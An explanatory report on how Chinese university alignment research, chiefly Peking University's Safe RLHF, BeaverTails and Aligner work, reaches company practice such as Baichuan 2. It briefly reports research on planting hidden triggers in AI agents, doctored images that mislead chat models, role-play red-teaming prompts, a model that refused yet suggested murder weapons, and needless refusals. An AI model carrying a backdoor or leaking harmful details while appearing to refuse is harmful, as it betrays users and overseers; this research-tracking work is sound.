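# How Chinese university alignment research reaches company practice

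## The question, the groups and the terms

Chinese companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI train their chat models to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. This is one part of alignment, which means training and testing an AI system so that it does what its developers and users intend and avoids harm. University and state laboratories write much of China's published alignment research. It is less clear how much of that research has reached the companies, or where the people who built the companies' safety training learned to do it. They may have learned in Chinese laboratories, abroad before returning to China, or on the job from publicly available papers.

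### From pre-trained model to chat model

A chat model begins as a pre-trained model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or part of a word. At this stage it only continues text. When a user types a question, it may answer or add more questions in the same style, because its training text contains many examples of both.

Developers turn a pretrained language model into an assistant in two further stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, they collect prompts with good answers written by staff, contractors or another model, and train the model to reproduce those answers. The second is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score for how much human judges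 would like it. If answers A and B score r(A) and r(B), the reward model's predicted probability that a judge prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. The chat model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the chat model towards answers that score well. A penalty keeps the chat model close to its fine-tuned version, because the reward model only approximates human preferences and a chat model that strays too far will produce answers that score highly but that people dislike. OpenAI published this sequence in 2022 as the method behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, so a Chinese company could follow it without help from any Chinese university.

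Developers train for safety at both stages, and this work is called safety fine-tuning. They add harmful prompts with refusals or careful answers to the supervised examples, and they add harmful prompts to the comparisons, with rules telling the judges what to prefer. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. When comparing answers to a question about poisons, a judge looking for the more helpful answer will often pick a different one from a judge looking for the more harmless one, and a single score has to combine both preferences. Peking University's Safe RLHF instead scores harm separately, using a second model. The difficulty therefore lies less in the algorithm than in deciding which prompts to collect, what to tell the judges and how many needless refusals to accept, and the people who make those decisions at a company are the ones who build its safety training.

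Some refusals do not come from this training. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), host Nathan Labenz reports on two weeks in China in July 2026. He describes services in which the model will often discuss a politically sensitive topic, but a separate monitor cuts the conversation off. An outsider who sees a Chinese chat app decline a request therefore learns little about how the company trained the model.

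### The laboratories

The best overview of Chinese safety research comes from Concordia AI, which Kwan Yee Ng, a member of its staff, describes in *AI Policy in China* as a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) places the main groups in Beijing and Shanghai.

PKU-Alignment is a team at Peking University in Beijing. Its work on Safe RLHF and the BeaverTails data set deals directly with safety fine-tuning. Its senior figure, Yang Yaodong, has also written on the social side of alignment and on weak-to-strong correction, in which a weaker model corrects a stronger model's answers.

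Tsinghua University, also in Beijing, has several groups. Concordia AI merged the Conversational AI group and the Foundation Model Research Center into one entry because Huang Minlie led the relevant safety work at both. The Natural Language Processing Laboratory has its own entry. Another Tsinghua team, the Statistical AI and Learning Group, has worked on attacks, including doctored images that mislead Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V.

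Shanghai AI Laboratory is not a university. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes it as a government-backed research institution whose main aim is to support the Chinese AI industry and whose stated focus does not include safety. It nevertheless built the safety test SALAD-Bench, and it runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for testing models. Its director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs an AI safety working group at TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026). The laboratory can therefore affect companies through standards as well as research, and companies can follow those standards without reading its papers.

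The natural language processing group at Fudan University in Shanghai has published research on unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a trained model), agents that adapt to social norms, watermarks for machine-written text, and the dangers of models using outside tools.

### Why universities matter here

Concordia AI's 2024 report identified 11 key safety research groups, mainly in universities. Staff collected papers on the safety of frontier models (large general-purpose systems and some specialised scientific ones) to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. They took the last two or three names on each paper, since those people usually guide the research, and counted a group as "key" if one such person had at least three papers. The count depends on how strict the requirement is. It fell from 13 in an October 2023 list to 11 because Concordia AI had raised the requirement,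 even though output was growing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, put the number at 24 by December 2024. University laboratories made up most of the increase, and company laboratories went from two to five. Part of that doubling may come from seven more months of papers in the database.

Output has grown faster still.

| Period | Chinese frontier safety papers per month | Source |
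|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 7 | Concordia AI |
| 2024 | 18 | Concordia AI |
| Mid-2026 | 50 to 60 | The Cognitive Revolution, from Concordia AI's database |

Labenz says output rose more than tenfold from "a couple" of papers a month in 2023. Based on Concordia AI's own figure for that year, the rise was seven- to ninefold. Labenz also compares this with output in the United States, which he puts at 50 to a few hundred papers a month, but the comparison relies on estimates he got from chatbots, so it is weak evidence.

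These counts measure publishing, so they omit a company that trains a model every few months but publishes nothing about safety. A method based on senior authors also picks up professors but misses doctoral students, who are the most likely to take jobs at Alibaba or ByteDance. "Mainly in universities" accurately describes the Chinese safety literature, but it is not evidence about who does the safety work inside companies.

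Universities also matter because China has few non-profits working on AI safety. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the safety field in the United States grew out of small non-profits that needed only one wealthy patron and no official permission. Non-profits in China face heavier government approval and keep mostly to conventional social services, so universities do the equivalent research. Labenz's account there is an impression, based on conversations with people he agreed not to name, but ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, which looks at funding, reaches a similar view. It says independent safety work in China has "basically no money". The 2016 Charity Law requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and it puts charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Graduates who care about AI risk have no established career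 path beyond an underfunded PhD track and a handful of posts, and families and employers expect them to take a "real" job eventually.

In the United States, people can learn safety research at a non-profit such as Redwood Research or METR before joining a company. This route hardly exists in China. Anyone there who learned safety research before joining a company very probably did so at a university, in a state laboratory or abroad, so the university groups are the natural place to look for a domestic supply of safety researchers.

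In July 2026 Labenz attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua's College of AI. The organisers said that neither the government nor the university had funded it, and Labenz took the money to be philanthropic. The hub plans to pay for its students to spend time at safety centres abroad and to bring foreign researchers to Beijing. If it does, fewer of Tsinghua's safety graduates will have purely Chinese careers.

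### Home-trained researchers and returnees

A home-trained researcher is someone whose degrees and research posts have all been in mainland China. A returnee earned a degree or held a research post outside the mainland and then returned to work on the mainland. Hong Kong is a separate category. Real careers often don't fit these definitions neatly.

A student who has never left China is home-trained, but if her doctoral supervisor spent ten years in London or California, what she knows may be largely what the supervisor brought back. A laboratory full of such students has domestic staff but partly foreign methods. Any count should therefore record separately where each person trained and where their supervisor did. The claim that "domestic laboratories trained the staff" can be true of where the staff studied but misleading about where their methods came from.

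A visiting year abroad is harder to classify. A doctoral student who spends a year at a foreign university and returns to finish a Chinese degree still counts as home-trained, with the visit noted, because they have neither a foreign degree nor a foreign job. A year abroad as a paid postdoctoral researcher makes the same person a returnee. This convention favours the home-trained side, since a year in a strong foreign group can matter more to someone's skills than a master's degree from a weak one. Short visits also tend not to appear in author lists, so any count will miss some of them.

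This report puts Hong Kong in a separate category so that readers can calculate the shares of returnees and home-trained researchers with Hong Kong counted either as abroad or as part of the mainland. Its universities operate under a different system from the mainland's and recruit internationally, but they are close by and many of their doctoral students come from the mainland. A researcher with a bachelor's degree from Wuhan, a doctorate from Hong Kong and a job in Shenzhen, for example, is not clearly a returnee or home-trained.

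Concordia AI's list raises two more problems of classification. Microsoft Research Asia has long trained Chinese researchers in Beijing, and the definition counts a post there as a mainland post even though the employer and research culture are American. ByteDance's Responsible AI team is the opposite case. Concordia AI left ByteDance off its map of groups because researchers in the United States had done the relevant safety work. These researchers work for a Chinese company but have not returned to China, so they are neither home-trained nor returnees, and a ByteDance paper doesn't prove that anyone in Beijing knows how to do what it describes.

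### Four channels and the traces they leave

Research can reach a company through people, published methods, data and tools, or joint projects. Each of these four channels leaves a different kind of record, and some are stronger evidence than others.

People who move from universities to companies leave the most visible trace. When a developer releases a model, it often publishes a technical report explaining how it built the model, and many of these reports list authors and their affiliations. Theses, personal pages and older papers then show where those authors studied. It is harder to establish what they did at the company. A name among two hundred authors proves employment but rarely proves that the person worked on safety, and only a list of contributions by task would settle that.

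The evidence that a company used a published method is a citation or a description that matches an earlier paper. A citation alone is weak evidence because it takes little effort to add. The standard RLHF method is American, so a Chinese company that describes ordinary RLHF has not shown that it drew on work from Peking or Tsinghua. A match on an unusual feature, such as a separate model that scores only harm, would be much stronger evidence, especially if the company's report came after the university's paper and cited it.

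For data and tools, the best evidence that a company used university work is a university data set named in the company's list of training material. A score on a university's safety test is much weaker evidence, since it shows only that the company measured its model that way. Companies often do not name their data, so they could use a lot of open university data and leave almost no evidence of it.

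Joint projects produce co-authored papers, shared models, joint laboratories or companies founded by professors. Concordia AI's 2024 report lists two examples. Researchers from Peking University and Tencent's WeChat AI planted hidden triggers in AI agents, and the Tsinghua work on image attacks had co-authors at the company RealAI. Academics and company staff worked on the same problem in both cases, but neither example shows that a result went into a product. Both also concern attacks on models rather than safety fine-tuning.

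Company documents contain little information about any of the four channels. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6% (The Indian Express, *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*). Firms may have run tests in private. But firms that seldom publish safety results will also seldom publish who designed the training or where the data came from, so a missing record is poor evidence that a channel was not used.

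### What each answer would look like

If domestic alignment laboratories were the main source of company safety practice, the people credited with safety work in company reports should include many former students of the Peking, Tsinghua, Shanghai and Fudan groups. Those former students should also be more common among them than among the same companies' other staff. Company safety methods should appear months or a few years after the groups' papers and share features with them that the American literature lacks.

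If returnees were the main source of know-how, the safety leads should hold foreign degrees or have worked at foreign laboratories, and a company's methods should change after they arrive. If their junior staff had all trained in China, a simple headcount would overstate the domestic laboratories' contribution.

It is also possible that neither group supplied much. Engineers with general machine-learning training could have read the public papers, downloaded open code and worked out the rest, perhaps alongside content-moderation teams that already knew what regulators would object to. Chinese rules require developers to pass a safety assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, so companies had a reason to build safety training even if they had hired no alignment researchers. Signs of this would be generic methods, mostly American citations, and safety staff who had previously worked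 in other areas, such as translation or search.

Separating these answers requires comparing a company's safety staff with the rest of its workforce. If most of its technical staff studied only in China, most of its safety staff will have too, so that finding alone is not evidence of the alignment laboratories' influence. For example, a safety engineer with a doctorate in computer vision from Zhejiang University is home-trained, but she didn't train in an alignment group. Evidence of the laboratories' influence would be their own graduates, data or methods appearing in safety work more often than the companies' ordinary hiring would explain.

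## Peking University's experiments: Safe RLHF and BeaverTails

PKU-Alignment's central idea is to treat helpfulness and harmfulness separately, from the first human label to the last step of training. The team published its labels, code and test results, so outsiders can check how the method works and how strong the evidence for it is. These details also help trace the work's influence, because a company that borrowed from it would probably have taken some of its peculiarities too.

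### How the team labelled answers

In ordinary RLHF, judges consider helpfulness and harmlessness together when they compare answers. For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked judges to rank answers separately on each. If a user asks how to make methamphetamine, an answer with full instructions ranks first for helpfulness and last for harmlessness. Under the annotation guide, judges ranking helpfulness ignore law and morality and consider only whether the answer does what the user wanted.

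The researchers started with more than 28,000 questions designed to provoke harmful answers, drawn from a collection published by the American company Anthropic and a safety test by Huang Minlie's group at Tsinghua. Alpaca-7B, a small chat model that Stanford researchers built on Meta's LLaMA, wrote several answers to each question the team selected. The model has seven billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

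More than 70 crowdworkers, all with a college education and good English, labelled the results in two stages. They first checked each question and its answer as a pair against 14 categories of harm: hate speech; discrimination; violence; financial crime and theft; privacy violations; drugs and weapons; non-violent unethical behaviour; sexual content; controversial topics and politics; misinformation about ethics, law and safety; terrorism and organised crime; self-harm; animal abuse; and child abuse. They labelled a pair "safe" only if it posed no risk in any category. Because they judged the two together, a pair with a dangerous question could still be safe if the answer removed the danger. They then ranked several answers to the same question, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. In the harmlessness ranking, they had to place every safe answer above every unsafe one.

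This procedure replaced one that had failed. For the first two weeks, workers judged safety and ranked answers in a single pass. They disagreed with the researchers about what made an answer to a harmful question harmless, especially whether a factual error counted as harm and how to treat topics such as gun control. Much of the ranking data was unusable. Splitting the judgement into 14 checks raised agreement in quality tests by about 15%.

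The annotation guide contains many of the decisions that shape a safety-trained model. A flat refusal, which the guide calls a "non-stick pan", counts as safe, but an answer that adds advice, facts or legal information ranks as safer. On politics, a safe answer usually gives both sides. Factual errors count as harm only when they involve safety, law or morality, so a wrong account of a Ukrainian election is labeled safe. A company that trained on these labels would build those choices into its model.

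| | Early version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 7,774 | 16,851 |
| Different question-answer pairs | 30,207 | 99,734 |
| Safety labels | 30,207 | 333,963 |
| Share labelled unsafe | 57.3% | 55.4% |
| Comparisons, for each of helpfulness and harmlessness | 30,144 | 361,903 |

Ji and colleagues describe the final version as 333,963 question-answer pairs, but that number counts labels, since about three workers labelled each pair. The workers agreed on whether a pair was safe 81.7% of the time. They agreed on which of two answers was more helpful only 62.4% of the time, and on which was more harmless only 60.9%, where chance would give 50%. The safe/unsafe label is therefore much more reliable than the rankings. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that their workers had similar cultural backgrounds and that some categories, such as child abuse and animal abuse, had few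 examples.

The team released BeaverTails under a licence that forbids commercial use (CC BY-NC 4.0), and used the same licence for its later data sets. A company could copy the method or ask the university for permission, and at least one, Baichuan, used BeaverTails. For other companies, the licence is a reason to avoid the data or not to disclose using it.

### Two scoring models

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) turned labels of this kind into a training method. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings alone, with the same formula as ordinary RLHF. A cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safe/unsafe labels, and gives more harmful answers higher scores.

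The cost model has two jobs. It must score the more harmful of two answers higher, and it must put unsafe answers above zero and safe answers below it. Its training loss, the number that training tries to make small, therefore has three terms:

loss = −log σ(C(h) − C(l)) − log σ(s(h) × C(h)) − log σ(s(l) × C(l))

Here C is the cost score, h is the more harmful answer, and l is the less harmful one. The sign s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the same function that turned score differences into probabilities in the reward model.

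In an invented example, the model gives an unsafe answer A a cost of 1.5 and a safe answer B a cost of −1. The ranking term is 0.08, because the model orders the pair correctly by a wide margin. The terms for A and B are 0.20 and 0.31, for a total of 0.59. If the model had given B a cost of +1, it would still have ordered the pair correctly, but it would have put a safe answer on the unsafe side of zero. The term for B would rise to 1.31 and the total to 1.99.

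Unlike the reward model, the cost model has a meaningful zero. Reward scores have no natural zero because only the differences between them matter. Dai and colleagues imagine an answer exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and give it a cost of zero, so that each safety label acts as a comparison with this answer. Without that zero, researchers could not state a limit on harm in terms of the score.

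The sign of the cost model's score correctly classified 95.6% of test answers as harmful or harmless in the first round of training, and about 85% in the next two. The model correctly identified the more harmful of two answers about three times in four.

### The limit and the multiplier

The chat model then trains to earn as much reward as possible while keeping within a limit on cost. Ideally every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that for every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues limit the average instead:

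maximise average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0

R is the reward and d is a number the researchers choose. The average cost may not exceed 0 when d = 0, or −3 when d = 3.

The Lagrangian method, a standard tool for such problems, turns the limit into a penalty. Training updates the chat model to maximise average R − λ × (average C + d), where the multiplier λ is the weight given to harm. A separate rule raises λ when the model exceeds the limit and lowers it when the model is within the limit. Dai and colleagues also divide by 1 + λ, which stops a rising λ from inflating the training updates. An answer's combined score is then (R − λC) / (1 + λ).

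Suppose answer A has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1.5, and answer B has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1.

| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | A |
| 0.2 | 1.42 | 1.00 | A |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | tie |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | B |
| 4 | −0.80 | 1.00 | B |

The two answers tie when 2 − 1.5λ = 1 + λ, which gives λ = 0.4. Below that value training pushes the model towards A, and above it towards B. Dividing by 1 + λ never changes which answer wins, because it shrinks both scores equally. (B's score stays at exactly 1 only because of the numbers chosen here.)

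The rule for λ works on its logarithm:

ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + α × old λ × (average C + d)

The learning rate α sets how fast λ changes, and the average cost is a running average of recent cost scores. Because the rule updates the logarithm of λ, λ can shrink towards zero but never become negative. If a model mostly gives answers like A, with λ at 0.2, d at 0 and α at 0.04, each update raises λ by about 1.2% at first and a little more as λ grows, so λ passes 0.4 after roughly 40 updates. From then on training favours answers like B, the average cost falls, and once it is below zero λ starts to fall too.

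The same example shows a weakness of limiting an average. A model that gave answers like A 40% of the time and answers like B 60% of the time would have an average cost of 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 1 = 0. It would satisfy a limit of zero even though 40% of its answers were unsafe. Dai and colleagues set the limit at zero in the first round and tightened it to −3 in the second and third, which leaves far less room for such a mixture.

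Safe RLHF also splits the penalty that keeps the chat model close to its starting point, subtracting half from the reward and adding half to the cost. If the full penalty is k, it lowers the combined score by (k/2 + λk/2) / (1 + λ) = k/2, so changing λ, the weight on harm, does not strengthen or weaken the penalty.

### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started with their own reproduction of Alpaca-7B, partly because it gave both harmless and harmful answers to the same prompt, which made for useful comparisons. In each round, the current model wrote three to six answers to every prompt, and crowdworkers labelled them. The team then trained new reward and cost models, and used both to train the chat model. The three rounds produced Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

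Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model and added the prompts that drew unsafe replies to the training set. Some prompts asked the model to play a role, and others asked for the advantages of something harmful. In one reply, Beaver-v1 declined to answer a question about murder weapons but also suggested some.

Crowdworkers and GPT-4 each compared answers from two models at a time. The team converted the outcomes into Elo ratings, as in chess, and fixed Alpaca-7B's rating at 1,000.

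| Measure | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, according to crowdworkers | 53.08% | 2.45% |
| Helpfulness rating, crowdworkers | 1,000 | 1,364 |
| Helpfulness rating, GPT-4 | 1,000 | 1,245 |
| Harmlessness rating, crowdworkers | 1,000 | 1,238 |
| Harmlessness rating, GPT-4 | 1,000 | 1,268 |

On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 238 points means winning about 80% of comparisons, and a lead of 364 points about 89%. The fall in harmful answers is too large for imperfect labels to explain.

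Baselines are needed to judge whether the results are due to Safe RLHF in particular. Ji and colleagues report several baselines in the BeaverTails paper, where GPT-4 compared each trained model with the original Alpaca-7B.

| Training method | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| Cost from 14 harm classifiers, highest probability | 74.0% | 64.5% |
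| Cost from 14 harm classifiers, average probability | 69.4% | 59.1% |
| One mixed ranking, no separate cost | 65.1% | 68.6% |
| Anthropic's published preference data | 64.9% | 66.2% |

The classifier versions resemble an approach that DeepMind used for its chatbot Sparrow. Averaging across classifiers probably did worst because an answer that falls into several categories isn't necessarily more harmful than an answer that falls into one.

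Dai and colleagues also tested fixed weights on harm, using R − νC with seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100. The extreme values improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and the middle values of 1 and 2 still did worse than Safe RLHF in GPT-4 evaluations. If λ settled at a constant value, Safe RLHF would be nearly equivalent to using a fixed weight. Its advantage must therefore come from how λ changes during training, from the division by 1 + λ, which the fixed-weight formula lacks, or from the tests having missed a good fixed weight between the values tried. Safe RLHF also still requires hand-tuning, since the researchers chose the limit, the starting λ and its learning rate for each round.

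The case for separate labels is also unsettled. In the Safe RLHF experiment, crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, against 61.7% when they combined the two into one preference. But agreement on the separate rankings in the final BeaverTails data was only 62.4% and 60.9%, about the same as for the combined preference. The datasets differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but separate questions evidently don't guarantee more consistent answers.

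### PKU-SafeRLHF and a fairer test of separate labels

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a successor to BeaverTails, allows a better test of this point. For the same questions and answers, annotators ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately and also gave a single overall preference. The dataset has 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-answer pairs with safety labels, and 166,800 comparisons. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) presented it at ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

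Language models generated most of the prompts. A 70-billion-parameter Alpaca built on Meta's Llama 3 produced 63.6% of them, and an uncensored model called WizardLM produced another 14.0%. Smaller Alpaca models based on three generations of LLaMA generated the answers. Twenty-eight annotators then labelled them jointly with an AI system, which made the labels more consistent.

The list of harms grew from 14 categories to 19. Endangering national security now comes first, and the list also includes disrupting public order, cybercrime, copyright and environmental damage. The category "controversial topics, politics" was removed. Each unsafe pair also has one of three severity levels. Minor harm is short-lived, and the person affected recovers without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and calls for professional or government intervention. Severe harm often affects whole groups,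 lasts a long time and requires a national or international response. The researchers drew on American film and television ratings, emergency management guidance, European game ratings and, most of all, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

The researchers trained three small models on each kind of data and compared each one with its untrained version. Each cell below gives the share of wins on helpfulness, then on harmlessness.

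| Base model | BeaverTails, separate rankings | PKU-SafeRLHF, single preference | PKU-SafeRLHF, separate rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 76.8% / 83.7% | 81.4% / 86.1% | 87.3% / 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 78.7% / 63.8% | 84.3% / 88.6% | 87.4% / 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 74.9% / 77.1% | 82.5% / 86.8% | 87.8% / 92.5% |

Separate rankings improved harmlessness by about 14 percentage points over a mixed ranking in the BeaverTails experiment, but by only 0.4, 5.4 and 5.7 points here. With cleaner data, ordinary RLHF gets most of the benefit, and a company with good labels might reasonably decide that a second scoring model doesn't justify the extra work.

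The BeaverTails column shows that the dataset, which contains answers from Alpaca 1, did best on harmlessness with that model and worst with Alpaca 2. This is probably because scoring models learn patterns specific to the model whose answers they were trained on. A company training its own model would therefore need its own comparisons, even if it used Peking University's prompts and categories.

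The team also trained a filter on the new labels, which separated safe from unsafe pairs with 93% accuracy, against 88% for Meta's Llama Guard 2. The comparison probably favours the team's filter, because the labels used to judge accuracy follow the team's own definitions. The filter was weaker on severity, catching 47% of minor harms and 64% of severe ones.

### What a seven-billion-parameter test cannot show

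Safe RLHF cut harmful answers on the test prompts from 53% to 2%, but it started from Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training. A commercial chat model has usually gone through data filtering and supervised training on refusals before RLHF starts, so this result does not show how much the method would improve a model that already refuses most harmful requests.

The team also wrote the test, which combined prompts for the 14 harm categories, prompts from public data sets, and a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks. Beaver-v3 therefore faced questions much like those it had trained on, and researchers with new methods of attack might have drawn harmful answers from it more often. Dai and colleagues do not report how often the model refused harmless questions or how it scored on mathematics or programming. A company would want both results before changing its training, because users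 notice needless refusals and lost ability.

The experiment covered single questions and answers, and used crowdworkers chosen for their English. A Chinese company has to handle long conversations in Chinese and, increasingly, models that use tools. Its regulator may also define harmful answers differently from the annotation guide.

The PKU-SafeRLHF researchers preferred models of seven or eight billion parameters because a single machine with eight A100 or A800 chips can train them. Ordinary RLHF already needs the chat model, a frozen copy of it, a reward model and a "critic" that predicts future reward. Safe RLHF adds a cost model and an estimate of future cost. This is a considerable engineering burden for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. However, a company has its own pre-training data, more supervised examples and larger collections of preferences than the team had.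 Ji and colleagues describe PKU-SafeRLHF as small compared with the datasets that commercial organisations build.

The experiments are better evidence about the transfer of skills. In 2023 a university team went through red-teaming, labelling, training two kinds of scoring model and reinforcement learning three times, and anyone who worked on it learned most of what a company's safety fine-tuning requires. Some of the industry's labelling skill also passed into the university's data sets. The BeaverTails crowdworkers had annotated text for commercial projects, and the 28 annotators of PKU-SafeRLHF had labelled data for major commercial language models.

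### Constrained reinforcement learning and American RLHF

The cost limit comes from constrained reinforcement learning, in which an agent such as a simulated robot is trained to maximize reward while keeping a total cost, such as the number of collisions, under a threshold. Dai and colleagues take their objective from 2017 work in this field by Yinlam Chow and colleagues. In Safe RLHF, the agent is a language model, its actions are the words it produces, and the cost model replaces the collision count.

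The Peking researchers had worked on constrained learning before they applied it to language models. On the code-sharing site GitHub, PKU-Alignment lists three projects from that field alongside Safe RLHF. *OmniSafe* (2023) is a software framework for running constrained-learning experiments. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides a common set of test environments. The third, Safe-Policy-Optimization, collects algorithms. It appears to be the SafePO that the survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* listed in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Safe RLHF has eight authors, five of whom also worked on Safety-Gymnasium.

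The technique was partly developed in the United States. The 2022 survey describes Safety Gym, which OpenAI researchers released in 2019, as one of the most popular benchmarks in the field. In the BeaverTails paper, Ji and colleagues cite both the OpenAI work and their own for the Lagrangian version of PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm they used. OpenAI also developed PPO.

The RLHF half of the method draws even more on the work of American companies. Its training procedure follows OpenAI's InstructGPT paper. Anthropic had described the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in 2022 and published many of the prompts. The base model came from Meta and the instruction data from Stanford, and OpenAI's GPT-4 served as a judge. The Peking team's contribution was to combine constrained reinforcement learning with RLHF, which Dai and colleagues claim to be the first to do.

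A company that reports a separate safety score could have learned to do so from Peking University or from Meta, whose Llama 2, also from 2023, scored helpfulness and safety with different models. Dai and colleagues discuss Llama 2 as an approach in which someone has to set the weights on the two scores by hand. A cost limit with a multiplier that changes during training would therefore be much stronger evidence of Peking University's influence.

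### Aligner and later work

The team also tried an approach that needed fewer resources. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) left the chat model unchanged and trained a small second model to correct its answers. The small model takes the user's question and the chat model's answer and writes an improved version. Its training data pair original answers with corrections by GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators. In a warm-up stage, the small model copies good answers so that it learns to leave them unchanged. It then trains on the corrections.

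The researchers attached one seven-billion-parameter corrector to 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, without retraining it. They report an average gain of 23.8% in harmlessness. For helpfulness they give two averages, 68.9% in the summary and 21.9% in the results section. According to the detailed results, the larger number averages two tests of everyday dialogue, one for empathy and one for reasoning. The smaller one averages helpfulness on the same two sets of harmful or sensitive questions used to measure harmlessness, so it better shows how safety and helpfulness trade off.

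Aligner's gains depended heavily on the starting model. On the two sets of sensitive questions, harmlessness improved by 47.0% and 70.7% for Alpaca-7B but by only 2.4% and 4.1% for Llama2-70B-Chat, which Meta had already trained for safety. On one of those sets, Aligner made Llama2-70B-Chat 6.6% less helpful. Aligner is a different method from Safe RLHF, but these results support the suspicion that tests on a model without safety training overstate what a company would gain.

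One advantage of Aligner for companies is that a developer can add it to a model quickly when a new problem appears, without access to the model's parameters. Some Chinese services already run a separate monitor that cuts off conversations, and a corrector could rewrite the answer at that point instead. The drawback is that a second model must run on every reply. Ji and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using smaller correctors.

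The team extended both lines of work in 2025. *Stream Aligner* corrects an answer sentence by sentence as the main model writes it, copying good sentences and rewriting bad ones. *Safe RLHF-V* applies the cost limit to models that handle images as well as text, and keeps the 2023 rule for updating λ.

Other researchers have mostly tried to improve on Safe RLHF. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) keeps the constraint but builds on a simpler training method without reinforcement learning. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty for breaking the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the chat model frozen and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model is writing. It also describes HC-RLHF, a 2025 method by Chittepu and colleagues that replaces the limit on average cost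 with a high-confidence guarantee of safety. This addresses the weakness in the example above, where a model with an acceptable average still gave unsafe answers.

Outside researchers have also reused the data and the scoring models. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) took 10,000 examples from BeaverTails and relabeled them with the team's reward and cost models, treating the scores as correct. This shows that others can use the released files, but it is not a replication, which would need new annotators and new test questions. It also carries any errors in the Peking scores into the new results. In the team's own tests, the reward model had ranked about one pair in five incorrectly.

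## Models that academics and companies trained together

The Peking University team tested Safe RLHF on small research models. The best evidence that its members also worked on a company's product is a technical report that academics and company staff signed together. Such papers can show that a link existed but not how common such links are, because companies choose what to publish.

### Baichuan 2

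Baichuan is a Beijing start-up that Wang Xiaochuan, the founder of the search company Sogou, set up in 2023. In September of that year it released Baichuan 2, a family of open models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and a chat version of each. The technical report, *Baichuan 2* by Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), has 55 authors in alphabetical order. A footnote gives the affiliation of seven of them as Peking University: Jiaming Ji, Borong Zhang, Xuehai Pan, Mickel Liu, Juntao Dai, Ruiyang Sun and Yaodong Yang. Six of the seven also wrote the BeaverTails paper, and Borong Zhang worked with them on Safety-Gymnasium. (The Yang who comes first in the list is Aiyuan Yang, not Yaodong Yang.)

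If the seven had brought their own method to the company, Baichuan 2's training would resemble Safe RLHF. On most points it does not.

| | Safe RLHF | Baichuan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring models | A reward model and a separate cost model | One reward model for both helpfulness and harmlessness |
| Limit on harm | Average cost must stay below a set limit | None described |
| Weight on harm | A multiplier that changes during training | None described |
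| Reinforcement learning | PPO with the Lagrangian method | Standard PPO |
| Models running during that stage | Six | Four |
| Attack prompts | Researchers attacked the model before rounds two and three | 10 experts and 50 outsourced workers wrote 200,000 |
| Extra step | None | DPO to fix specific weaknesses |

Stanford researchers developed direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chat model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Baichuan used it at the start of safety training because it could fix specific weaknesses with little labelled data. Baichuan then used PPO with the combined reward model.

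Baichuan almost certainly did not use Safe RLHF for the released chat models. Yang and colleagues list the four models that PPO used, and the cost model that Safe RLHF requires is not among them. Timing may be part of the reason. Dai and colleagues published Safe RLHF in October 2023, a month after Baichuan 2, so the university team was probably still finishing the method while the company trained its models.

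Most of the influences the company acknowledges are American. The reward model's loss function follows InstructGPT, and the labelling principles resemble those of Anthropic's Claude. Yang and colleagues also compare the reward model's behaviour with that of Meta's LLaMA 2. The company's reward model picked the better answer 81.5% of the time when one answer was significantly better, but only 54.5% when the gap was small enough to count as "unsure".

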